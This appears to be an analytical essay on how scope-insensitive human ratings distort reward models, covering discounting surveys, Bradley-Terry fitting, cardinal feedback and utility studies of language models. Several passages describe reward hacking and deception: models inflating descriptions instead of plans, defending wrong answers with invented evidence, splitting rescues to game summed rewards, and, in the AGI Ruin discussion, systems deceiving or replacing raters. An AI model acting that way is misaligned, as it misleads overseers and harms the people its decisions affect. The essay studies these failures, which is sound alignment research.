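Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, tested how much the result depends on the question. He gave 401 people several versions, some of which brought considerations such as uncertainty to mind while others kept them out of view. The implied discount rates varied widely. Responses to many versions showed no preference for the present generation over future ones, which implies a rate of zero and makes one life in a century worth one life today. Cropper and colleagues had found that it took 44 lives in a century to equal one today. Given this variation, the figure of 44 can't be a stable measure of how much Americans care about their descendants. Frederick's results don't show that people value all generations equally either, because the wording of a question can leave out a relevant consideration as easily as it can introduce an irrelevant one.

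When a goal is decades away, the choice of question can change which plan looks better. Suppose one plan saves 1,000 people now and another saves 10,000 in 50 years. At the median discount rate that Cropper and colleagues found, the second plan is worth about 900 lives today, so the first is better. At a rate of zero, the second is ten times as good.

The reason for discounting also matters. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes discounting a future outcome because it will bring less benefit from discounting the benefit itself because it comes later. A planner who thinks the second plan has only a 50 per cent chance of working will reduce its value to 5,000 lives. If the planner then applies a discount rate from a survey in which people had already allowed for uncertainty, the planner counts the same doubt twice, and the value falls to about 450.

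Discounting could make the majority's answer about extinction consistent with counting future people. At a constant 3.8 per cent a year, an endless future with 130 million births a year would be worth about 3.4 billion lives today. Adding the 1.6 billion deaths in the second step gives 5 billion, still fewer than the 6.4 billion deaths in the first. But this works only if the rate stays at 3.8 per cent forever. Cropper and colleagues also fitted a formula in which the rate keeps falling towards zero, and under that formula an endless future has infinite value.

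## What a system learns from ratings that understate scale

If a developer fitted a reward model to judgements like these, the reward would respond to scale as weakly as the raters did. Sometimes this would make no difference to what the trained system does, but it could lead the system to save a hundred people instead of a million.

### One curve, four decisions

Suppose that raters score an outcome that saves n lives as:

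R(n) = log₁₀(1 + n)

Suppose raters give a score of 0 to saving nobody and, beyond the first few lives, about one more point for each tenfold increase in lives saved. Spending on the imaginary flood projects rose in a similar way. Suppose also that the raters would value every life equally if they thought about it, so their scores misrepresent their values.

| Decision | Fewer lives | More lives |
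|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 1,000 lives: 3.0 | 1,000,000 lives: 6.0 |
| Risk | 1,000 lives for certain: 3.0 | Even chance of 1,000,000 lives or none: 3.0 |
| Rewards added together | Ten projects that save 10 lives each: 10.4 | One project that saves 1,000,000 lives: 6.0 |
| Vivid description worth one point | 1,000 lives, described vividly: 4.0 | 10,000 lives, described plainly: 4.0 |

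These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments. Researchers have tested related effects in trained language models, but on ordinary tasks such as summarising text, not on decisions about numbers of lives.

Ratings that understate scale do no harm when a system chooses between two certain outcomes, because the larger one still gets the higher score. Any score that always rises with the number of lives would lead to the same choice. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* argues more generally that reward models only need to put answers in the right order.

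In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in training. In a common method, a language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favours each answer according to how far its reward is above the group's average. Choi and colleagues instead used only the ranking, giving the best of eight answers +2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between. On summarising and chat tasks, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters generally improved faster when trained on the ranking than on the size of the rewards.

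The spacing of scores matters as well as their order, because scores that are too close together slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still make training extremely slow if it gives likely answers nearly the same reward. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support this. The logarithm may even help. Among plans that save 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 people, a proportional score puts the first two only 0.1 per cent of the range apart, while R puts them 40 per cent apart. A nearly flat response, like the one in the bird survey, would be a bigger problem.

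The curve does change the decision when outcomes are uncertain. An even chance of saving a million people has an average score of 3.0, the same as saving 1,000 for certain, although it saves 500 times as many people on average. If the chance fell to 49 per cent, the system would choose to save the 1,000. A system that valued lives equally would take the gamble at any chance above 1 in 1,000.

This calculation assumes that the system scores each possible outcome and then averages the scores. If raters instead scored the whole plan, including the odds, the reward model would learn directly what they think of the gamble. But a system that has to work out a gamble's value from its outcomes needs more than a ranking of those outcomes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) reached this conclusion mathematically, for environments in which chance affects what happens, in *Invariance in Policy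 Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

Adding rewards together produces the largest error in the table. Ten projects that save ten people each score 1.04 apiece, so together they outscore a project that saves a million. A single project would have to save about 26 billion people to match them, more than three times the world's population. Any flattening curve has this grouping problem, and a system could exploit it. One project that rescues 100 people scores 2.0, but the same rescues presented as 100 separate projects score 30.1.

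Developers add rewards together, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a reward can be reshaped in many ways without changing its ranking of answers, but the choice of shape matters once rewards are added. In its experiments, language models improved substantially when each reward was flattened at high scores before being added. The flattening helped because it made it harder for a very helpful answer to compensate for being harmful. Applied to lives saved, the same flattening keeps a million rescues from counting for much more than a hundred.

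### Cheaper ways to raise the score

If a score rises by one point for each tenfold increase in lives saved, a vivid description that adds one point raises the score as much as saving ten times as many people. That equals 9,000 more lives for a plan that saves 1,000 people, and 9 million more for a plan that saves a million. A language model can add a moving story about one survivor in seconds, whereas saving ten times as many people may be impossible. Training to raise the score would therefore tend to produce better stories before it produced better plans. If the score were proportional to lives saved, a story that added as much as 9,000 lives would hardly affect a choice between plans that save millions.

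The closest evidence from trained systems concerns other features that are easy to add to an answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how language models learn during training to write longer answers, which earn more reward without being more helpful or accurate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models of human preferences can also rely too much on vagueness and agreement with the user.

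Correcting one bias may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers stop rewarding length, training puts more pressure on other features, most likely agreement with the user and expressed confidence. It also cites an experiment in which language models learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. People approved of the models' answers more, although the answers were hardly more accurate. A system would be doing something similar if it improved the description of a plan instead of the plan.

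These biases do not appear in every dataset. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found no clear difference in length between the answers people preferred and those they rejected, although the answers were all short. None of this work varied vividness and the number of lives together, so the one-point bonus is an assumption and could be much too large or too small.

### What pairwise choices measure

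When raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them, developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), still dominates current practice. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, the formula is:

probability that a rater chooses A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Writing P for this probability and rearranging gives the gap between the rewards:

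r(A) − r(B) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

The gap depends only on the share of raters who choose A. It is 0 if they are evenly split, ln 3 (about 1.1) if 75 per cent choose A, and ln 99 (about 4.6) if 99 per cent do. If 99 per cent of raters choose the larger number of lives in each of two comparisons, the gap is the same in both, even if the difference in lives is much larger in one.

| Comparison | Extra lives saved | Agreement | Reward gap |
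|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives or 10 | 990 | 99% | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 lives or 1,000 | 999,000 | 99% | 4.6 |

The raters may know that the second difference is about a thousand times as large as the first, but pairwise comparisons can lose this information because they record only which option each rater prefers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a similar example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally important.

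Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons would recover the missing sizes if raters made mistakes exactly as the formula describes and researchers repeated each comparison without limit. But suppose that raters valued lives in proportion to their number and chose 1,000 lives over 10 in 99 per cent of cases. The formula would then predict that they choose 1,000 lives over 1,000,000 less than once in 10<sup>2000</sup> attempts. People misread questions or press the wrong button far more often than that, and these mistakes would hide the true difference.

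Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, as Whitfill and Slocum note, so the reward model has to estimate agreement from similar pairs. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that many repeated comparisons would recover one person's values under the formula, but that this does not simply carry over to a group of raters with different values. If 60 per cent of raters choose A, every rater may slightly prefer it, or 60 per cent may care a great deal while the rest mildly disagree.

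### Why the right order may not identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum distinguish ordinal feedback, which shows only which answer is better, from cardinal feedback, which also shows by how much. They prove that no training algorithm using only ordinal feedback can always select the best available model.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts, and can be put in terms of lives:

| | Plan from model 1 | Plan from model 2 |
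|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Saves 1,000,000 lives | Saves 1,000 lives |
| Second prompt | Saves 10 lives | Saves 1,000 lives |

A developer who values all lives equally should choose model 1. Another developer might care so much more about the second prompt that they should choose model 2. Both would say that model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and model 2 to the second. The algorithm therefore receives the same data from both developers and has to choose the same model, which must be wrong for one of them.

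The theorem doesn't show how often algorithms go wrong in practice, and its result would be irrelevant if one model could give the best answer to every prompt. But training often makes some answers worse while improving others. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a training run, the average result improved, but 27 per cent of the examples finished worse than they started. Without information about the size of these changes, the algorithm can't determine whether the gains outweigh the losses.

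### Asking how much better

One way to recover size is to ask people to choose between gambles. In the standard gamble, a researcher might ask what chance of saving a million people, with nobody saved otherwise, is as good as saving 1,000 for certain. If saving nobody is worth 0 and saving a million is worth 1, that chance is the value of saving 1,000. Someone who values lives equally would answer 1 in 1,000, while someone whose values really followed R would answer 1 in 2.

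In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that complete and consistent choices between gambles determine the value of every outcome, apart from the choice of zero and unit, which is like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Skalse and colleagues worked out what this implies for the rewards of a system that acts in a series of steps. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applied the standard gamble to people's choices about money. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) allowed for mistakes in such choices but tested its method on a simulated person. Neither experiment trained a language model.

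Raters' choices between gambles would reveal their own value curve, which may still understate scale. Olivola and Sagara found that such choices also depend on the death tolls people have recently seen. A reward model trained on those choices would accurately reproduce the curve, along with the influence of whatever death tolls the raters happened to remember.

Another approach is to measure every improvement in a common unit, as Whitfill and Slocum did with money. Five raters compared more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers and said how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. This took only 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing an answer. In one experiment, the researchers used the responses to choose between models that differed on only three prompts, then asked the raters which model they preferred overall. Training on the money values selected a preferred model 90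 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for training on choices alone.

They also trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the full dataset, one with money values and one without. On new examples, both versions favoured the preferred answer about 51 per cent of the time. When examples were weighted by the money at stake, the figure was 56.7 per cent for the version trained with money values and 52.8 per cent for the other. The version trained with money values did worse on differences of style. These modest gains are what one would expect if cardinal feedback shifts effort towards the more important cases.

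Choi and colleagues' success with rankings is consistent with this. They discarded the score sizes from a reward model trained on pairwise choices and compared only answers to the same prompt, whereas Whitfill and Slocum collected new information about size and used it to settle trade-offs between prompts.

Willingness to pay is a doubtful remedy for scope insensitivity. Whitfill and Slocum proved that training on enough such ratings will always select the best model, but the proof assumes that what people say they would pay equals the difference in value. If raters answered as the Atlanta shoppers did, the system would learn that saving 200,000 birds is only 10 per cent better than saving 2,000. Whitfill and Slocum's raters saw both answers, which usually makes people more sensitive to scale, but no one has shown that this would be enough for large numbers of lives. Asking raters to make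 trade-offs between numbers of people avoids the limits of a household budget, but Finkel and Johnson found that the responses depend on whether the question starts with lives or with costs.

### Stated strength of preference

Raters can also say how strongly they prefer an answer. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, raters chose a label from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta used these labels to set a margin, m, in the quantity that training tries to reduce:

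loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)))

In one version, the margin m was 3 for a significantly better answer, 2 for a better one, 1 for a slightly better one and 0 for the rest. A larger margin trains the reward model to score the two answers further apart. The margin made the model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference. Meta still dropped it for Llama 3, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learns the margins from the data instead of having them set by hand, and reports results at least as good as those of earlier methods in chat, reasoning and safety tests.

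However, a few labels can't convey a thousandfold difference. A rater would probably call saving 1,000 people "significantly better" than saving 10, and saving a million "significantly better" than saving 1,000, so both pairs would get a margin of 3.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used preferences from 227 raters to compare several signals of preference strength. They trained reward models to score two answers further apart when the signal was stronger, then tested the models on a separate benchmark. Using agreement between raters as the signal improved accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry method. Using raters' stated strength of preference improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times did not help. The study did not test language models trained with these reward models. Agreement also can't recover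 scale when nearly everyone agrees, as in the two comparisons of lives.

### When the order is wrong

A developer who knew that raters followed R could convert their ratings back to numbers of lives using n = 10^R − 1. An error of 0.3 points would roughly double or halve the estimated number, but the conversion would preserve the order of the ratings. No such conversion is possible when raters give different numbers of lives the same score, or when the order changes with the form of the question.

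If raters gave lower scores to larger rescues, as compassion fade implies, a system trained on their ratings would choose to save 100 people instead of 300, even when both outcomes were certain. Further training would make that choice more consistent. Most large experiments found that responses stayed flat as the numbers grew instead of falling, so reversals caused by the question's format are probably a more common danger. In Slovic's airport experiment, people gave more support to saving "98 per cent of 150 lives" than to saving 150. A system trained on those ratings could earn more reward by replacing a count with a percentage, without changing the plan.

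Bansal and colleagues compared rating formats in ordinary training data. People scored some answers separately from 1 to 7 and also compared answers in pairs. The two methods disagreed in about 60 per cent of 500 comparisons, mostly because one of them produced a tie. They produced opposite winners in 14 per cent of all comparisons, or about a third of those where both produced a winner. The format does not explain all of this disagreement, because even within the same format, one person's choice matched the majority of three others only about 63 per cent of the time.

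The researchers then trained one reward model on scores and another on pairwise choices, both supplied by a language model, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results in pairs, the model trained on choices raised the success rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on scores. The feedback format therefore affected what the models learned, and which model looked better depended on how people judged the answers.

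Wording can also change which of two requests people rate as more harmful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When one request was clearly more harmful than another, 7.9 per cent of the ratings scored the less harmful one more than 15 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

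More data may not correct such errors. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that if raters pay close attention to some comparisons and little to others, the Bradley-Terry method can rank answers in an order the same raters would reject after careful thought, however many comparisons it learns from.

Pairwise comparison may still be the better way to get the order right. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people judged answers that researchers had deliberately made better or worse. Rankings from pairwise comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for scores from a list of criteria. The difference was smaller when measured by how often the better answer won (0.67 against 0.54). A developer could use comparisons to establish the order of outcomes, then add questions about gambles or trade-offs to estimate the distances between them.

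## Whether language models judge scale better than people

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, trained their reward models on a language model's scores and choices. A model can judge thousands of plans and do the arithmetic every time, but whether it handles scale better than the shoppers in Atlanta has depended heavily, in experiments so far, on how the researchers asked and on whether the outcomes were sums of money or people in need.

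### Ratings of money

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The answers show how a model converts amounts of money into happiness ratings, not that it feels anything. Nine of the models were chat assistants, and the tenth was a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

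When the chat models rated each sum in a separate prompt, their ratings followed power functions with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. With an exponent of 0.37, winning £12 is rated about 4.5 times as high as winning £0.20, while with an exponent of 0.01 it is rated only 4 per cent higher. The base model's exponent was about 0.07, so the low sensitivity to the amount won probably doesn't come only from training as an assistant.

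Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the sums with their own earlier ratings in view, and then rated them all together in one list. Marks and Vollberg repeated the whole procedure with percentage changes in a share price. The table gives the range of exponents for these two models.

| | Rated alone | Earlier ratings in view | Rated in one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of money | 0.16–0.20 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.87–0.98 |
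| Share price changes | 0.26–0.43 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.98–0.99 |

Joint evaluation also makes people more sensitive to scale, but rarely this much. The list format may explain part of the rise in the models' exponents, since a list might lead a model to spread its scores evenly whatever the items are. It can't explain all of it, because the exponents also rose when the models rated one item at a time and could refer only to earlier ones.

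The scale's upper limit of 50 points explains some of the curve. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £0.20 to £2 an average of 38 points. If a win of £0.20 gets 38, a win of £12 can get at most 50, which keeps the exponent below 0.07. But the limit doesn't explain why such a small win scored so high, when a score near zero would have left room for larger prizes. Marks and Vollberg suggest repeating the test with a scale that has no upper limit.

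The flat ratings mostly did not carry over to choices between a certain sum and a gamble with even odds. Five of the nine chat models, including Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it paid more on average and at most 10 per cent of the time when it paid less. The others were less reliable, and GPT-4o-mini took the gamble 54 per cent of the time even when it paid less. A developer who wants a model to judge scale should therefore prefer its choices, or its ratings of several plans in one list, to its score for a single plan. However, the choices involved sums of up to £12, and comparing average payoffs is a standard exercise that is common in training data, so the models may not choose as well when lives are at stake.

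### One child or millions

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested 16 models on appeals for people in need and collected about 52,000 answers. In most experiments, a model could give $0 to $5, in whole dollars. The first experiment compared an appeal for a named child with one that gave statistics about millions of people. The child received $4.06 on average and the statistical victims $3.79, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations.

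Lee and Feeley's pooled result for people is about 0.10 on the same measure when there is a single victim, and publication bias may explain even that. So the models, on average, showed a bias that people may not have. One possible reason is that their training text contains many charity appeals built around one victim. A model could learn the pattern from these appeals whether or not they work on donors.

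The average conceals very different models, as these five examples show.

| Model | Gift to the child | Gift to statistical victims | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, assistant | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
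| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Raiyan concludes that alignment training, which rewards answers that human raters like, amplifies the bias. The main evidence is that the effect is about three times as large in the Llama 3 70B assistant as in its base model. But the difference in dollars is nearly the same, at 99 cents and 86 cents. The effect looks much larger in the assistant mainly because its answers varied less, and it always gave the child $5. Results from a smaller pair of Llama models are inconclusive, because the assistant gave $5 to everyone and the base model often failed to produce a usable answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 have also had alignment training, and their answers tended in the opposite direction.

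Asking the models to reason made the bias worse. Without reasoning, they gave the child $3.00 and the statistical victims $2.83. When prompted to think step by step about the situation and the effective use of the money, they gave the child $3.26 and the statistical victims $2.84. Raiyan suggests that each step adds another emotional justification, but did not analyse the reasoning to check. Only a prompt to think about lives saved per dollar removed the gap ($3.15 against $3.23). That prompt more or less supplies the standard to apply, so the result shows that models can follow a standard they are given.

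Explaining the bias to the models didn't reduce it either. In the experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave less to the child after such an explanation. The models gave the child as much as before and the statistical victims 18 cents less, although they could nearly always describe the bias correctly when asked.

Comparing the options side by side did not make the models decide by the number of victims, although it had made them decide by the amount when the options were sums of money. When the models divided $5 between the child and a fund for the statistical victims, they gave $2.47 to the child and $1.28 to the fund. Cash prizes in a list differ only in amount, but these options also differed in how much the models knew about the recipients.

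Another experiment varied the number of victims directly, from one to 3 million. The models' average gift fell from $3.29 to $2.38, a scope elasticity of about −0.02. The bird survey's elasticity was just as close to zero, but positive. Raiyan calls the fall in gifts psychophysical numbing, although a falling total is closer to compassion fade. There was also no clear reason to give more as the number rose, because it was the number of people in need, not the number the gift would help, and $5 does no more good in a famine of 3 million than in a smaller one. The number of victims explained only 6 per cent of the variation in gifts, and none of it for two of the models.

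This objection applies less to the comparison between one child and eight, because eight children can use more money than one can. When the appeal described every child fully, one child received $3.60 and eight received $3.59. Most large experiments on people have found the same lack of increase.

### Exchange rates between lives

Pairwise choices can also yield a numerical value for each outcome. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two outcomes at a time, such as receiving $10 and saving a child from a terminal illness, and asked which they preferred. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then assumed that an outcome's utility varies around an average, μ, with standard deviation σ, and fitted both numbers to the choices with the formula:

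probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent and a gap of 1 into 84 per cent. For N lives in country X, they fitted a logarithmic curve to the resulting utilities:

U<sub>X</sub>(N) = a<sub>X</sub> ln(N) + b<sub>X</sub>

An exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two groups' curves give the same utility. By this measure, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, valued roughly 10 American lives as much as one Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives as much as one atheist's.

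These figures sound like extreme prejudice, but a weak response to numbers can produce them too. If two countries' curves have the same slope, a, the formula gives:

lives in X equal to one life in Y = e<sup>(b<sub>Y</sub> − b<sub>X</sub>) ÷ a</sup>

Suppose b is 0.5 higher for Y than for X. It then takes 1.65 lives in X to match one in Y if the slope is 1, and 10 if the slope is 0.217. The preference between countries is equally strong in both cases, and only the sensitivity to numbers differs. A model with very low sensitivity to the number of people saved will therefore seem to value one life in Y as much as many lives in X, even if its preference for Y is slight.

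The curve's good fit is also weaker evidence that models value lives logarithmically than it first appears. Mazeika and colleagues left out goods for which the curve fitted badly. As with the Bradley-Terry formula, the utilities also depend on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, which need not match how much more the model values it. However, the researchers also offered the models lotteries, and in more capable models a lottery's utility came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. This should happen if the utilities measure the size of preferences as well as their order.

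Critics object that the models' answers depend on which option comes first and on the lack of a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues accept that some models always answer "A", or always "B", when they have no clear preference. They interpret this as expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and utilities fitted this way predicted the models' other choices better.

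That is a good reply about order, but it doesn't show what a model would do if it could call two outcomes equally good. Many slight preferences between nationalities might then become ties, and slight preferences are enough to produce a rate of 10 to 1 when the slope is shallow.

The rates also depend on what the model is doing when it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues had found stable utilities across seven languages, different wordings and long stretches of unrelated computer code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied the task, asking five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task.

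The order of outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but their relative utilities changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio of utilities across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that must be sampling error, because the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if the true ratio is the same in every setting. But some of the shifts did affect the order. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other settings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) likewise finds that several rankings together predict a model's choices better than a single one.

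Unlike the study by Trhlik and colleagues, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) varied the number of lives saved. For Qwen3.5 9B, one of the models it covers, the top three outcomes in a comparison of people saved in different countries each saved 60 people and the bottom three each saved one, so the number mattered more than the country at both ends of the list. In a separate comparison of species, saving 60 humans had a utility of 2.91, saving two humans 2.27 and saving one cockroach −2.16. Saving 30 times as many people therefore added only about an eighth of the distance between the cockroach and the 60 humans. The order is right, but this would be a very weak response to scale if the distances were meaningful. They may not mean much in practice, because differences in utility did not show up in the quality of the models' work.

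### Stated values and actual decisions

A developer might try asking a model how it weighs lives, or telling it how to. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on medical decisions. For each patient, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked the model how likely the illness was, then worked out what relative weights on a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain its decisions. They also asked each model to state these weights.

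| Model | Decisions that fit its stated costs | Decisions that fit the inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred costs had an advantage because they came from the decisions themselves. But the costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning matched fewer than a third of its decisions, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random. All four models overstated how much weight they gave to missing an illness compared with raising a false alarm.

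When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the decisions usually moved in the right direction, but the costs implied by those decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. A model's decisions may therefore not treat every life as equal, even if its written answers do, and instructing it to do so may not be enough. Each decision concerned one patient, so the size of the problem for large numbers of lives is unknown.

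### Predicting people and copying their mistakes

Models can predict some human judgements better than other people's answers do. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to 2,907 Americans and to GPT-5.4, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other respects. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 68 per cent when it reasoned first (correlations of 0.33 and 0.36).

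The model can have this advantage without a better understanding of people than they have of themselves, because its answers are more consistent. When people saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later, they chose the same story only 74 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 repeated its choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Another person's answer is also affected by that person's lapses and unusual tastes, which don't affect a model that steadily follows the majority. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs.

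Methods that predicted choices better did not always estimate values better. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it valued a longer life, relative to income, about 45 per cent more than people did, but when it reasoned first, it valued a longer life more than twice as much as people did. But the order of the two stories affected its direct answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's answers, and in the opposite direction, so option order was still a problem in 2026.

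A model that predicts people well can copy their insensitivity to scale, because an error that most people share is part of what it has to predict. A perfect forecast for the bird survey would change as little with the number of birds as the shoppers' answers did. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether the model recovers people's preferences or reproduces their biases. At least one human pattern seems to carry over. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its discount rate fell as the delay grew, as the median American's did for lives saved.

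A language model can match people's usual answers without reacting as people do when the details change. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that older models matched people's moral ratings of 30 scenarios, but their ratings barely moved when a few changed words altered the meaning. People rated campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about the same. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes larger commercial models overreacting to changes. Spelling out the harm that a social media user would cause moved people moderately towards banning the user, but some models reversed their preference completely.

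Sensitivity to scope also depends on how answers change with the size of the outcome, so a model that agrees with people about familiar cases could be more or less sensitive than they are. The life stories can't show which, because each choice concerned one life. Abdel Haq and colleagues propose testing models where the right answer is known and people often miss it. Slovic's airport experiment is such a case. A model that judges scale well should not score "98 per cent of 150 lives" above "150 lives", even though a model that accurately predicts people's ratings should.

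## Whether human ratings can guide an AI with long-horizon goals

A reward model that accurately predicts ratings like those in the airport experiment will reproduce the raters' mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay popularised the idea of scope insensitivity, believes such mistakes would be fatal in a sufficiently powerful AI system. Other researchers doubt this, partly because they disagree about what training on ratings produces. Long-horizon goals add another difficulty, because nobody can check a rating against the result until it is too late for the check to be useful.

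### The argument from systematic error

In item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". More data doesn't remove errors that most raters share, and a more accurate reward model only reproduces them more closely. A system that searches for the highest-scoring plan will tend to find plans that raters overrate. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised the rewards people assign would kill them.

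There is some evidence for the first half of this argument. *Human feedback is not gold standard* (2024) found that an answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people saw in it. It also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. But this falls far short of showing that such training could lead to extinction. Yudkowsky's case for that relies on a separate claim, that a powerful system can also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the people who give them.

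*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects team members' comments on the whole list. The two researchers who commented on item 20 agreed that raters make systematic errors, but didn't accept that these must be fatal. One hoped to make the oversight process smarter than the AI it oversees, so that the AI couldn't easily exploit the remaining errors. The other was unsure whether people could correct their own feedback well enough where it matters most.

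### Rating a fixed set of outcomes

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue on LessWrong, Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss why the errors would be so dangerous. Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would cause a catastrophe rather than a modest loss.

Tyre first considers the usual method, in which people rate the system's own answers. Training then rewards the misleading answers that raters miss and penalises the ones they catch, so the deception that remains becomes more sophisticated. To avoid this, he suggests that people score a fixed set of outcomes, described in news reports, in fiction or by a computer program, so that the system has no influence over what they see. He notes, however, that the developer would still train the system against a reward model fitted to those scores, and the system could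 learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

A fixed set would at least make scope insensitivity easy to detect. The developer could include the same outcome affecting 100, 10,000 and a million people and check how much the scores change, as in an ordinary scope test.

Wentworth replies that a reward model can be approximate, but must be approximately right everywhere. He thinks human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations, not just slightly biased. His example is a day at a theme park, where queues take up 95 per cent of the time but perhaps 30 per cent of the memory. People neglected duration in the same way when they judged how painful it had been to hold a hand in cold water. Tyre answers that errors about extremely unlikely situations may not matter, but he accepts that powerful AI would create many situations nobody had foreseen.

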